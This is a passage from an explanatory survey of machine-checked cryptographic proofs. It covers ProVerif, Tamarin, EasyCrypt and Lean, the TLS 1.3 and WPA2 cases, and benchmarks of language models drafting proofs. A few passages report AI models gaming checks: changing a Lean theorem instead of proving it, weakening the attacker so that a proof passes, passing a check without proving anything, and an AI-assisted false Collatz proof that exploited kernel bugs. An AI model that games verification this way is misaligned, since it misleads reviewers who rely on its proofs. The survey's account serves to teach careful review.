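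The equations in a tool's model also limit which attacks it can find. For example, applying exclusive-or (XOR) to a string twice with the same value restores the original string, and a model without this rule will miss any attack that uses it. A model that treats a curve point as an indivisible symbol would miss the Bluetooth attack for the same reason that Lindell's proof missed it.

A typical property in Tamarin is that the attacker never knows a key that a user installs. Tamarin searches for a run that violates the property. If the search finishes, it gives either a proof or a counterexample, which is a step-by-step trace that a person can inspect. The search may never finish, because no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. When an automatic search gets stuck, users can guide Tamarin by hand. ProVerif simplifies the problem by overestimating what the attacker can do, so it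 sometimes reports an attack that could not happen or ends without an answer.

Analyses of real protocols can be slow. ProVerif took about an hour to analyze TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects most web traffic, while Tamarin needed about a week and 100 gigabytes of memory. Barbosa and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons.

Some claims are harder to check than secrecy or authentication. To show that a voting system hides people's votes, a tool must compare whole sets of runs to establish that an attacker cannot tell two versions of an election apart. In 2021, the only fully automatic method for unlimited runs required the two versions to match so closely that it could not handle vote privacy.

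If ProVerif or Tamarin verifies a property, no sequence of messages in the model violates it. The result doesn't give the probability of an attack, and it isn't evidence that the encryption itself is secure.

### Computational tools: adding up small differences

A symbolic proof of the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol assumes perfect encryption, so it doesn't show that the protocol is secure with real encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that the protocol remains secure with real encryption, even against attackers who alter messages, provided the implementation uses a standard encryption scheme that has itself been proved secure. Such results require the computational model, in which messages are strings of bits, the attacker is any program with limited running time, and an attack succeeds with some probability.

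Computational tools mostly check game-based proofs. A game is an experiment in which an attacker interacts with the scheme and wins by, for example, telling which of two messages someone has encrypted. The attacker's probability of winning the real game is usually too hard to calculate directly. The proof therefore changes the game in small steps until the probability is obvious, and bounds how much each step can change it.

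In one simple textbook scheme, the sender encrypts a message m by picking a random n-bit number r and sending r along with F(r) XOR m. F is a function with a secret key, and its outputs should look random to anyone without the key. The attacker sees at most q encryptions.

- Game 0 is the real experiment, which the attacker wins with probability p₀.
- Game 1 replaces F with a truly random function. If this changed the attacker's success by much, the attacker could serve as a test for telling F from a random function. The assumption about F is that no such test has an advantage above some small number ε, so p₀ and p₁ differ by at most ε.
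- Game 2 hides every message with fresh random bits. It differs from Game 1 only if the same r comes up twice, which happens with probability at most q²/2^(n+1).

In Game 2 the ciphertext carries no information about the message, so the attacker wins exactly half the time. The attacker's advantage over guessing in the real game is then at most the sum of the differences:

|p₀ − ½| ≤ |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − p₂| ≤ ε + q²/2^(n+1)

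With n = 128 and q = 2^40 (about a trillion messages), the last term is 2^−49, less than one in 500 trillion. With n = 64 and q = 2^32, it is ½, and the theorem guarantees nothing, because an attacker's advantage over guessing can never exceed ½ anyway. The proof is correct in both cases, so a tool that checks it will accept it in both, and someone still has to put in the real numbers.

Published proofs may have dozens of such steps, and a mistake in any one can invalidate the total. EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for game-based proofs, has one logic for showing that two programs behave alike and another for bounding the probability of a rare event such as a repeated r. Barbosa and colleagues consider it the closest of these tools to proofs on paper. CryptoVerif can find many of the steps itself from a built-in catalogue of game changes, which works particularly well for key exchange. SSProve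 is a library for writing game-based proofs in the proof assistant Rocq.

The choice of tool affects which code users have to trust. CryptoVerif users have to trust CryptoVerif's code, and EasyCrypt users have to trust both EasyCrypt's code and the automatic solvers it calls. Rocq's general-purpose kernel checks SSProve proofs. Users also have to trust most symbolic tools, because these tools implement complicated search procedures and few of them produce a proof that another program could check.

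According to *ShannonProver*, computational proofs of standard schemes in EasyCrypt took experts from several weeks to several months, and the proof for ML-KEM, a recent US standard designed to resist quantum computers, took more than ten experts one or two years. The paper's AI system rebuilt two of the older proofs within hours, but a human expert had written the specification it started from. That specification contains the scheme, the security definitions and the assumptions, so it could also contain most of the errors in the previous section that came from the wrong protocol or the wrong attacker.

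*Formal verification*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, advises newcomers to start with a simple symbolic tool and move to ProVerif or Tamarin if they need to express more. It recommends a computational tool for those who want to put limits on attack probabilities or translate a game-based proof from a paper. Starting with a simple tool is a sensible way to limit effort, but someone whose claim includes a probability will also need a computational tool. Proof Ladders, an online tutorial, works through one key exchange in several tools of both kinds, so readers can compare what each requires.

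### Program verifiers: code against a specification

A proof about the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol is little use if the programmer forgets to check the name in the second message. Program verifiers are designed to catch this kind of mistake. The user supplies the code and a specification, usually preconditions on the inputs and postconditions on the outputs. A postcondition here might be that the function accepts a reply only if the name in it matches the party that A contacted. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification, often with an automatic solver. The specification can also be a second program that is slow but easy to read, and the fast version must be equivalent to it.

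If the verifier proves every obligation, the code meets the specification on every input that satisfies the preconditions. Testing cannot establish this for cryptographic code, which has too many possible inputs to try. Barbosa and colleagues count 24 vulnerabilities reported between January 2016 and May 2019 in the cryptographic library of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source package. They also mention a speed improvement to its GCM code that nearly reached users and would have let attackers forge any message.

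Correct code can still leak secrets through its running time. To check for this, a verifier needs a leakage model, which specifies what an attacker can observe. This is commonly the branches a program takes and the memory addresses it uses. The verifier then proves that two runs that differ only in their secrets produce the same observations. The guarantee is more reliable when the tool examines machine code, since compilers sometimes optimize away protections in the source. These models do not cover power consumption, and they did not cover the processor features behind the Spectre and Meltdown attacks.

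Verified code can now run as fast as unverified code. In a comparison of implementations of Curve25519, a popular elliptic curve, the fastest verified one ran about 26 percent faster than a well-known unverified C implementation and matched the fastest unverified assembly implementation. Firefox and Google's BoringSSL library both include verified cryptographic code.

Proving that code correctly implements an algorithm does not show that the algorithm is secure. A verifier could certify a flawless implementation of OCB2, which is insecure. To show that a program is secure, someone has to connect the proof about the code to a proof that the design is secure. Almeida and colleagues did this for the hash standard SHA-3. They used EasyCrypt for the design and Jasmin, a language for verified assembly code, for a fast implementation, and they also proved that the implementation's running time does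 not leak secrets. It was the only implementation surveyed by Barbosa and colleagues that had all of these guarantees.

### TLS 1.3: flaws found, and one missed

Earlier versions of TLS had gone through a long cycle of attacks and patches. For version 1.3, the designers asked academic researchers to analyse the 28 drafts.

Automated tools helped find problems in TLS 1.3 while it was still being designed. Cremers and colleagues analysed draft 10 with Tamarin and found a potential attack in which someone could impersonate a client resuming an earlier session. The designers fixed it in draft 11. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi used ProVerif to find an attack on the authentication of clients that send data before the server has replied, and draft 13 fixed it. A later Tamarin analysis of draft 21 found unexpected behaviour that prevented some strong authentication guarantees. The analysts could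 also update a machine-checked model for each new draft more easily and reliably than a proof on paper. The designers helped by making small changes that simplified the proofs with almost no loss of speed.

The final standard appeared in 2018. In 2019, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack that all of these analyses had missed. TLS 1.3 lets two parties authenticate each other with a pre-shared key, a secret they already have in common, instead of certificates. A party that receives a message made with this key treats it as coming from the other holder. But many machines act as both client and server. An attacker who doesn't know the key can send such a machine's messages back to it, and the machine then completes a session with itself and wrongly authenticates the other end as its partner.

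*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), by a co-author of the ProVerif analysis, explains how that team's models missed the attack. The symbolic model's authentication property was too weak, because it held whether the key connected a client to its server or to itself. The team's computational model, in CryptoVerif, gave each key to exactly one client and one server. The standard did not require this, so the model contained a defence that the real protocol lacked. This is the same type of error as in Lindell's Bluetooth proof, and mechanizing the TLS proof did not prevent it.

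The co-author defends the analyses on two grounds. The first is that they stated their scope, and none claimed to exclude this attack. The second is that the attack has little practical effect, because a client connected to itself will soon receive data that makes no sense and drop the connection. The first point is fair, although it helps only people who read the scope. The second is less convincing. Drucker and Gueron point to proxy servers and peer-to-peer networks, where every machine acts as both client and server. *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) treats the attack as a special case of a more general one. If three machines share a key, an attacker can redirect the first machine's connection from the second to the third without the first detecting it. No machine is connected to itself in this case, and the connection may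 work normally.

Housley and colleagues say that authentication with these keys relied on an implicit assumption that exactly one client and one server know each key and never switch roles. They recommend either limiting each key to one client and one server or tying both identities to the connection. Lowe had repaired Needham–Schroeder in much the same way, by adding a name.

The tools were capable of finding the attack. *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA* (2021) describes how researchers at the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab, who already knew what to look for, found it with CPSA, another symbolic tool, and verified two defences.

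### WPA2: two proofs and a gap between them

WPA2 protects most Wi-Fi connections. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes it as two separate mechanisms, a handshake that sets up keys and a layer that encrypts the data. Researchers had published proof sketches for the handshake in 2005. Vanhoef (2017) recalls in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that they had proved the handshake's key stays secret, and that the encryption had its own security proof. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack in more than a decade.

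Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found one in how the two parts interact. The client installs the key when it receives the third of the handshake's four messages, and starts counting its encrypted messages from zero. It uses the count as the nonce, and the encryption is secure only if no nonce repeats under the same key. If the client's confirmation gets lost, the router resends the third message, and the client reinstalls the same key and resets the count. An attacker can cause this by blocking the confirmation, and can then decrypt messages.

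Both theorems were true. The key remained secret, as the handshake proof had shown, and the encryption proof did not cover repeated nonces. Neither proof included the step of installing the key, so checking each by machine would not have revealed the problem.

Only informal arguments supported the first fixes. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens published variants of the attack that bypassed both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. The standard is more than three thousand pages long. Their Tamarin model includes the handshake, the renewal of keys for group messages, the resending of lost messages and a power-saving mode that had looked irrelevant to security.

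The Tamarin model could not assume perfect encryption, because in an ordinary symbolic model a repeated nonce does no harm. It therefore included a rule that gives the attacker the key after seeing two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce. In practice, nonce reuse usually reveals less than that, so a proof that holds under this rule is stronger. The model showed the known attacks when it had no countermeasures, and Tamarin proved that certain countermeasures keep the keys secret and ensure that the handshake authenticates both sides.

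Cremers and colleagues list their model's remaining assumptions. For instance, its clients store only the latest group key. A client might have to track several to avoid reinstalling a group key, and the analysis did not cover that kind of reinstallation. A reviewer can check a particular device against this list.

### Matching the claim to the tool

Barbosa and colleagues warn that even experts can find it hard to work out the exact claim in a computer-aided proof. They still want standards bodies to use the tools, so that discussion can focus on the claim instead of whether the proof's steps are right. The last column of the table lists what that discussion would have to cover.

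| Claim | Suitable tools | What a positive answer leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn a key or impersonate a party by intercepting, replaying or redirecting messages | ProVerif, Tamarin | The strength of the cryptography, the probability of an attack, and any role or key-sharing arrangement missing from the model |
| An attacker cannot tell two situations apart, such as who cast which vote | ProVerif, Tamarin, for some such claims | The same points, and forms of privacy that the tool cannot express |
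| Breaking the scheme is at least as hard as a stated problem, up to a stated probability | CryptoVerif, EasyCrypt, SSProve | Whether the problem is hard, whether the bound is useful at real key sizes, and whether products follow the scheme in the proof |
| Two secure components remain secure together | Tamarin, with both components in one model | Interactions and device behaviour that the joint model omits |
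| The code does what the standard requires | Jasmin and other program verifiers | Whether the algorithm is secure, whether the specification matches the standard, and often the compiler and the hardware |
| Running time reveals no secrets | Jasmin and other verifiers with a leakage model | Power consumption, processor features outside the leakage model, and changes by the compiler if the tool checked only source code |

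## Errors to look for in arguments drafted by language models

Before a verifier can check a protocol, someone has to write a formal model of it, state the properties to prove and often supply the proof. Language models can now draft all of these, as well as proofs in ordinary prose, and researchers have measured how well they do it. Newer models now outperform all those tested, so the scores are dated. The errors are more useful to a reviewer because they show which parts of a draft need the closest reading.

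### Proofs in prose

In *AICrypto*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 30 proof problems from cryptography courses at a leading university. The problems cover encryption, pseudorandomness and one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The problems had never been online, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

Experts wrote a reference solution and a five-point scoring rubric for each problem. Two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, each graded every answer three times. On a sample of about 300 answers, the average of the six grades correlated at 0.90 with human grades. Each tested model attempted the whole set three times, and its best total counted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4 percent and OpenAI's o3, set to high reasoning effort, scored 82.9 percent, while nine of the 17 models scored below 60 percent. The human "experts"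 scored 94.0 percent, but they were the students with the top five scores on each exam or assignment, so the study doesn't compare models with working cryptographers. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier.

A score of 85 percent also doesn't mean that 85 percent of the proofs were correct, because incomplete proofs can earn partial credit. In one problem, the rubric gives two points for constructing a counterexample, two for proving that it is a one-way function, and one for showing that it has the required weakness. An answer with no valid security reduction could still earn three of the five points. Partial credit is fair in an exam, but someone relying on the argument needs a complete and valid proof.

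### Formal models of protocols

Early work on formal models used simpler input. CryptoFormalEval, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether language models could find flaws in protocols. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these protocols were written in a compact notation that lists who sends what to whom, rather than in the ordinary English of a standard.

*CrypFormBench* is much broader, with 700 files for seven verifiers, including Tamarin, ProVerif and EasyCrypt. It tests nine language models on explaining these files, writing them from a description, filling gaps in them, translating them between verifiers' languages, and repairing them. It runs the verifier on each file a model produces and compares the verdict, safe or unsafe, with the known answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 48.7 out of 100. When it wrote files from a description, only 15 percent ran well enough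 to get a verdict, and 62 percent of those verdicts were right. When it filled gaps in existing files, 62 percent got a verdict, and 93 percent of those verdicts were right.

These are the oldest results here, from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the problem was unfamiliar syntax. In a test on a tenth of the data, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average share of newly written files that ran, from 6.6 percent to 24.9 percent. Current models probably make fewer syntax errors. These errors waste time but seldom mislead anyone, because the verifier rejects the file.

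A file that runs and gives the expected verdict can still be wrong. Most protocols in the benchmark have several security goals, and a single verdict of safe or unsafe doesn't show whether the file covers them all. For two of the verifiers, each goal was also scored separately. Accuracy then fell by about 10 percent on average for gap-filling and repair, and by more for files written from scratch, partly because some goals were missing or wrong.

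Xiao and colleagues tested newer systems on a harder task. They wrote English descriptions of ten protocols in the style of an internet standard, then made 139 altered versions, 101 with a harmless change to the message exchange and 38 with a planted flaw. Each system had an hour per description to produce a complete Tamarin model, including the lemmas (the properties to prove). Their own system, MASTA, divides the work among three agents. One writes the protocol rules, one writes the lemmas, and one reads Tamarin's results and decides which of the other two must fix what. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect.

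| System and language model | Message exchange matches the expert's | Lemmas match | Verdicts match | Harmless changes captured | Planted flaws detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| MASTA, Qwen 3.5-plus | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

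Even the best system failed to reproduce about 30 percent of the expert's lemmas. All systems had to follow a template that fixed names and word order, so most of these mismatches should be real differences. However, the comparison could reject a lemma logically equivalent to the expert's.

The verdict scores account for proofs that succeed for the wrong reason. A secrecy lemma typically covers only values that a run of the protocol has marked as secret. If a faulty rule stops every run before any value is marked, the lemma covers nothing and Tamarin still proves it. Xiao and colleagues therefore give less credit to a proof that is shorter than the expert's. If the expert's proof takes 40 steps and the system's takes 10, the system gets a quarter of a point. This measure is rough because it also penalizes good proofs that happen to be short.

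MASTA has a more direct safeguard, an executability lemma, which Tamarin proves by finding at least one honest run that gets through the rules written so far. The system checks this lemma after adding each rule, so a failure shows which rule caused it.

MASTA's perfect score on planted flaws is less impressive than it looks. A system gets credit if Tamarin reports an attack on at least one of the lemmas that should fail, so a model so faulty that every lemma failed would also get a perfect score. Claude Code's score of 0.75 understates its ability to find flaws, because the scoring counts timeouts and models that didn't run as missed flaws.

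On five of the protocols, the researchers removed the agent that assigns fixes and let the other two judge their own work. The scores for lemmas, verdicts and planted flaws fell to zero. This drop probably has more to do with MASTA's design than with any general inability of language models to review their own drafts, because OpenCode used the same language model, reviewed its own work and scored well above zero.

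In *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a person review the language model's work before it reaches Tamarin. They consider meaning a bigger obstacle than syntax. The language model first fills in a form that records which values are new in each run, what each message contains, what each party checks before it accepts, what Tamarin should prove and what the attacker can do. Where possible, the language model quotes the sentence that supports an entry. A person then confirms or edits the entries, and the system generates the Tamarin model from the reviewed form.

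A long form takes a long time to review, so each entry has a priority:

priority = max(1 − evidence, 1 − consistency) × impact

Evidence measures how directly the description supports the entry, consistency measures how well the entry fits the others, and impact measures how much an error would affect the final verdict. One entry in the paper is that a message is encrypted, supported by a quotation from the description. Its evidence and consistency are both 1 and its impact is 0.9, so its priority is 0. That priority is reasonable if the language model interpreted the quoted sentence correctly. But the model also assigns these scores, so an entry based on a confident misreading can end up at the bottom of the list.

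Separate checks catch some of these cases, such as a party using a value before anyone has generated it. The design is also meant to stop automatic repairs from weakening the attacker just to make a proof succeed, much as a coding agent might suppress a failed test.

### Proofs in EasyCrypt

*Scratchy* (Ren, Li and Zhang, 2026) introduces 114 tasks built from official EasyCrypt files. In 64 of them a language model has to write a missing proof, and the other 50 are multiple-choice questions. The paper tests Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 under six conditions, with one attempt per task in each condition. A proof counts as correct if EasyCrypt accepts it.

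Without any information about how the parts of the proof relate, the four models together passed 5 of 256 attempts (2.0 percent). A rough written outline of these relations raised the rate to 4.3 percent, and a detailed diagram of the route to the goal raised it to 21.1 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best with the diagram, at 28.1 percent. A diagram with shuffled arrows gave 9.4 percent, so its content seems to matter as well as its presence. However, some of the other conditions also left out details of the source file, so the diagram may not explain the whole gain.

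The models answered at least 97 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly in every condition. Someone who judged them by such questions would greatly overestimate their ability to write proofs.

These pass rates underestimate what a language model can do when it has a verifier to work with. Claude Opus 5 proved none of the 64 targets without the extra information and nine with the diagram. *ShannonProver* reports that the same model, used through its ordinary command-line interface, completed a full security proof of ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme used in TLS, in eight hours. The ShannonProver system, which lets agents try a step, read EasyCrypt's response and go back if necessary, took five hours, cost about $420 and reworked about a fifth of its lemmas. The targets differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the chance to correct errors probably explains much of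 the gap.

In these tests, the system could not alter the final theorem or the definitions that experts had supplied. This prevented a shortcut seen in Lean, where models have changed a theorem instead of proving it.

The results for CMAC, a message authentication code, were less complete. Experts supplied 333 statements from an earlier development, and the system only had to prove them. It proved 299, or about 90 percent. Another 29 remain unfinished, including the final security theorem, so this effort has not yet produced a complete machine-checked proof. Unlike the ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof, the CMAC proof scripts had never been public, so the language models are less likely to have seen them in training.

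### Five errors and how to recognize them

The most basic error is to use a fact that is false or does not apply. One AICrypto problem required a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random. Several models answered with a function that writes the string twice, and wrote that its output looks random, but comparing the two halves shows that it doesn't. In another problem, several models wrote that the inverse of a one-way function is also one-way. But reversing the inverse means computing the original function, which is easy by definition. Such proofs use the correct terminology, so a reader who skims them will miss the error.

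Agents make this error in EasyCrypt too, but there the verifier rejects the step. In a ShannonProver test without the system's aids, an agent chose an irrelevant lemma because its name resembled names in the goal, and spent more than 25 minutes trying to apply it. In Scratchy, 30 of the 202 failed attempts with the full diagram tried to rewrite an expression that was not there.

Language models also write reductions without showing that the reductions work. When one AICrypto problem required a public-key encryption scheme and a proof of its security, 15 of the 17 models constructed a correct scheme, but none gave a complete proof. The high-effort version of o3 set up the right reductions but did not rigorously analyze how they would behave. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in another problem, where many models had a workable idea and constructed plausible attackers but reasoned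 unsoundly about them.

They also print a proof by o3 that received zero points, without giving the reason for the grade. The proof has at least one visible flaw. It defines a function f that returns only zeros if the first half of its input is all zeros, and otherwise behaves like a known one-way function. The reduction is given an output of the known function and has to find an input that produces it. It is meant to set aside inputs whose first half is all zeros, but it tests whether the output begins with zeros, which is irrelevant. A reader can catch this kind of error by asking what information the reduction has at each step.

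Some proofs leave out a step. In the encryption problem, DeepSeek-R1 omitted the argument that extends security from one encrypted bit to many. In another problem, several models showed how an attacker could tell two encryptions apart by comparing two values, but never checked that the values differ. The values always differ, so the conclusion was still true.

Newer models skip steps too. One Scratchy task is to prove that a program hides which database record a user wants, meaning that what the server sees doesn't depend on the choice. The program contains a loop, so the proof has to state what stays the same in both runs on every iteration. With only the written outline, GPT-5.6 Sol left this condition out, and EasyCrypt reported an unproved goal. With the diagram, the model stated the condition and the proof passed. In a prose proof, a word like "clearly" or "similarly" may be the only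 sign of such a gap.

A verifier gives no warning when a requirement is missing from the properties it is given to check. In CrypFormBench, DeepSeek-R1 translated an authentication protocol from the standard ISO/IEC 9798 into the verifier Scyther's language. It left out the claims that Scyther was supposed to check, as well as the steps in which a participant receives messages. As a result, an insecure protocol appeared safe. The only sign of a missing requirement is that the list of properties is shorter than the list of requirements.

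The language model may also change the protocol. When asked to complete a Tamarin model of NAXOS, a key exchange protocol, Grok-3 added an instruction that sends the secret key over the network. Tamarin then reported an attack, although NAXOS is secure. This error is easy to recognize because the attack trace shows an honest participant giving away the key, but a change that hides a real attack leaves no trace to inspect.

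The studies mention two other errors without giving a clear example of either. CrypFormBench lists a weakened attacker among the causes of false "safe" verdicts, but its example is the ISO/IEC 9798 translation with the missing steps and claims. Xiao and colleagues guard against models that pass only because the protocol never runs, but they don't show one. Both errors are worth checking for because a reviewer can read the attacker's abilities in the model and run an executability lemma in a few minutes.

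### Which errors people make too

All five errors have close counterparts in proofs and models by human experts.

| Error in the draft | Check that exposes it | Similar error by people |
|---|---|---|
| A false or misapplied fact | Test the fact against the definition, or have a proof assistant check the step | The designers of XMSS-T expected a random function to meet a condition that it almost certainly fails |
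| A reduction not shown to work | Write down what the reduction receives, what the attacker sees and what comes out, or formalize it | The simulator in the OAEP proof cannot always answer requests once the attacker has the target |
| A missing step or condition | Ask for a reason at every step, or look for unproved goals in a proof assistant | The OCB2 proof overlooked that a receiver could break the scheme's own rule |
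| A requirement with no lemma | Match each requirement to a lemma, then plant a known flaw and see whether the verifier finds it | An authentication property for TLS 1.3 was too weak to rule out the Selfie attack |
| A changed protocol | Compare the model with the protocol document message by message, and replay any reported attack | Lindell's Bluetooth proof hashed whole points where real devices hash one coordinate |

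The agent that chose a lemma by its name also made the same kind of mistake as human readers who were misled by OAEP's two meanings of "plaintext awareness". This overlap is some evidence against the view that AI errors are unlike human ones, so a reviewer can start with the checks that already work on human drafts.

The errors differ more in how elementary they are. A student should notice that a string written twice doesn't look random, whereas experts missed the flaw in OCB2. A reviewer who knows only human drafts may skip the simple claims to concentrate on the difficult ones, which would be a mistake with a language model's draft. However, the most elementary examples come from the 2025 models in AICrypto, and newer models may make such errors less often.

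Two kinds of human error do not appear in these studies' error analyses: wrong numbers, such as Bellare's figure for HMAC, and gaps between two correct proofs, like the one in WPA2. Their absence is weak evidence that language models avoid them, because the models had little opportunity to make them in these tests. In Scratchy and ShannonProver, the theorem came with its probability bound already written, and Tamarin models contain no probabilities. None of the tests required a language model to choose key sizes or decide whether two separately proved components are safe together.

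## Reading a machine-checked proof before trusting it

A proof assistant rejects an invalid proof, but it accepts a valid proof of the wrong claim. So someone who receives a proof with the words "checked in Lean" still has to check that the proven theorem matches the intended claim.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who began a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, set out this work as four questions in November 2026, on the Xena blog:

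1. Does the statement in Lean say the same thing as the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof pass only because of a bug in Lean's kernel?

Buzzard was writing about OpenAI's October release. For many of its papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

The questions matter more now that people write less of the code. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People who spend that long on a formal proof know what its main theorem states, but nobody has that knowledge of code that an AI system wrote in eleven days.

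### What the theorem says

Buzzard starts with the statement. His two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, has this as its second line:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The symbol ℕ means the natural numbers. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) prints the statement that Anthropic's Claude actually proved. It has three more conditions, which require a, b and c to be greater than zero.

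Other familiar symbols can mislead. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes code in which 12^(1/7) was meant to be the seventh root of 12. Lean treated 1/7 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to zero, so the expression equalled 12⁰, or 1. Lean also returns zero, without warning, for division by zero and for the square root of a negative number. Security bounds are full of fractions and exponents, so a reader has to know what kind of number each symbol refers to.

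Someone may have already checked the formal statement of a famous theorem or conjecture. Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, includes statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis, and its maintainers have checked both. Statements that need definitions from outside Mathlib can be very long. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

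A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is good evidence against some mistakes, because if the list were missing a group, the theorem would be false and therefore unprovable. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets too much into the list, because the theorem would still be true but would establish less.

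Engineering claims also tend to need long statements. In *ProsaBuddy*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) work on proofs that the tasks in a computer system will always meet their deadlines. They say that stating a single lemma, with all its definitions and assumptions, often takes several hundred lines. A problem in a well-known benchmark of competition mathematics takes at most 20 lines.

The Lean code may also concern a theorem other than the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

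*The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the pages of its own website, Artificial Wasteland, and finds the same kind of gap on a smaller scale. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove. Language models write the site and also looked for these mismatches, so they may have missed others.

### What compiling leaves open

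Compiling a Lean project checks that Lean accepts everything in its files, which can take a powerful machine. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on his own computer, it ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling can run parts of the code, and code from an AI system could in theory delete his files.

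A successful build shows only that Lean found no errors in the files it processed. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises readers to check that the file with the main theorem is one of them. It also asks authors to specify which version of Lean they used, because an update can stop old code from compiling. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the latest release, although nothing was wrong with their theorems.

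A Lean proof can compile even if it has gaps. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so an author can draft the rest of an argument before filling in the details. But a theorem can depend on a `sorry` in a lemma several files away, and searching the theorem's own proof for the word won't reveal it. An author can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

The command `#print axioms` finds both problems by tracing everything a theorem depends on. For a finished proof, it should list at most three axioms, all standard. One says that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Another allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third concerns sets formed by treating related elements as the same. Anything else on the list is a placeholder or an assumption that someone added.

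A cryptographic assumption can appear either in the theorem's statement or in the list of axioms the proof uses. A theorem of the form "if factoring is hard, then this scheme is secure" includes the assumption in its statement, so a reader will find it there. If the author instead declares the assumption as an axiom, the theorem looks unconditional, and a reader can find the assumption only by checking the list of axioms.

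### Whether the code proves that statement

Even after these checks, the theorem may not mean what it appears to. Lean lets authors redefine notation, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, so a project could prove something that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a reasonable precaution, since a model rewarded for passing a check may find a way to pass without proving the theorem. For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator.

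Comparator needs a separate file, called the challenge, that contains the intended statement with a placeholder instead of a proof. The tool then checks that the submitted project proves exactly this statement and uses only permitted axioms. Whoever wrote the proof doesn't control the challenge, so redefining a symbol in the project can't change the statement being checked.

This procedure had a large test on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, certifies that the proof meets all four of Buzzard's criteria. The statement comes from Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Community members wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent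 tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

Libraries rarely contain a vetted statement of a security claim. Someone has to write the challenge file, and other people have to agree that it describes the right protocol and attacker before the comparison is very useful.

### The kernel fault of July 2026

Buzzard's last question is about the kernel, which had a serious bug as recently as July 2026. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes its discovery. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. The disproof contained no placeholders and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid.

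Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The kernel had skipped a check when handling one kind of definition. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel with this bug could accept a proof of anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that the logic behind Lean was sound.

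The Collatz code also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, although running a second checker is supposed to protect against such mistakes. Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which a newer version had already fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

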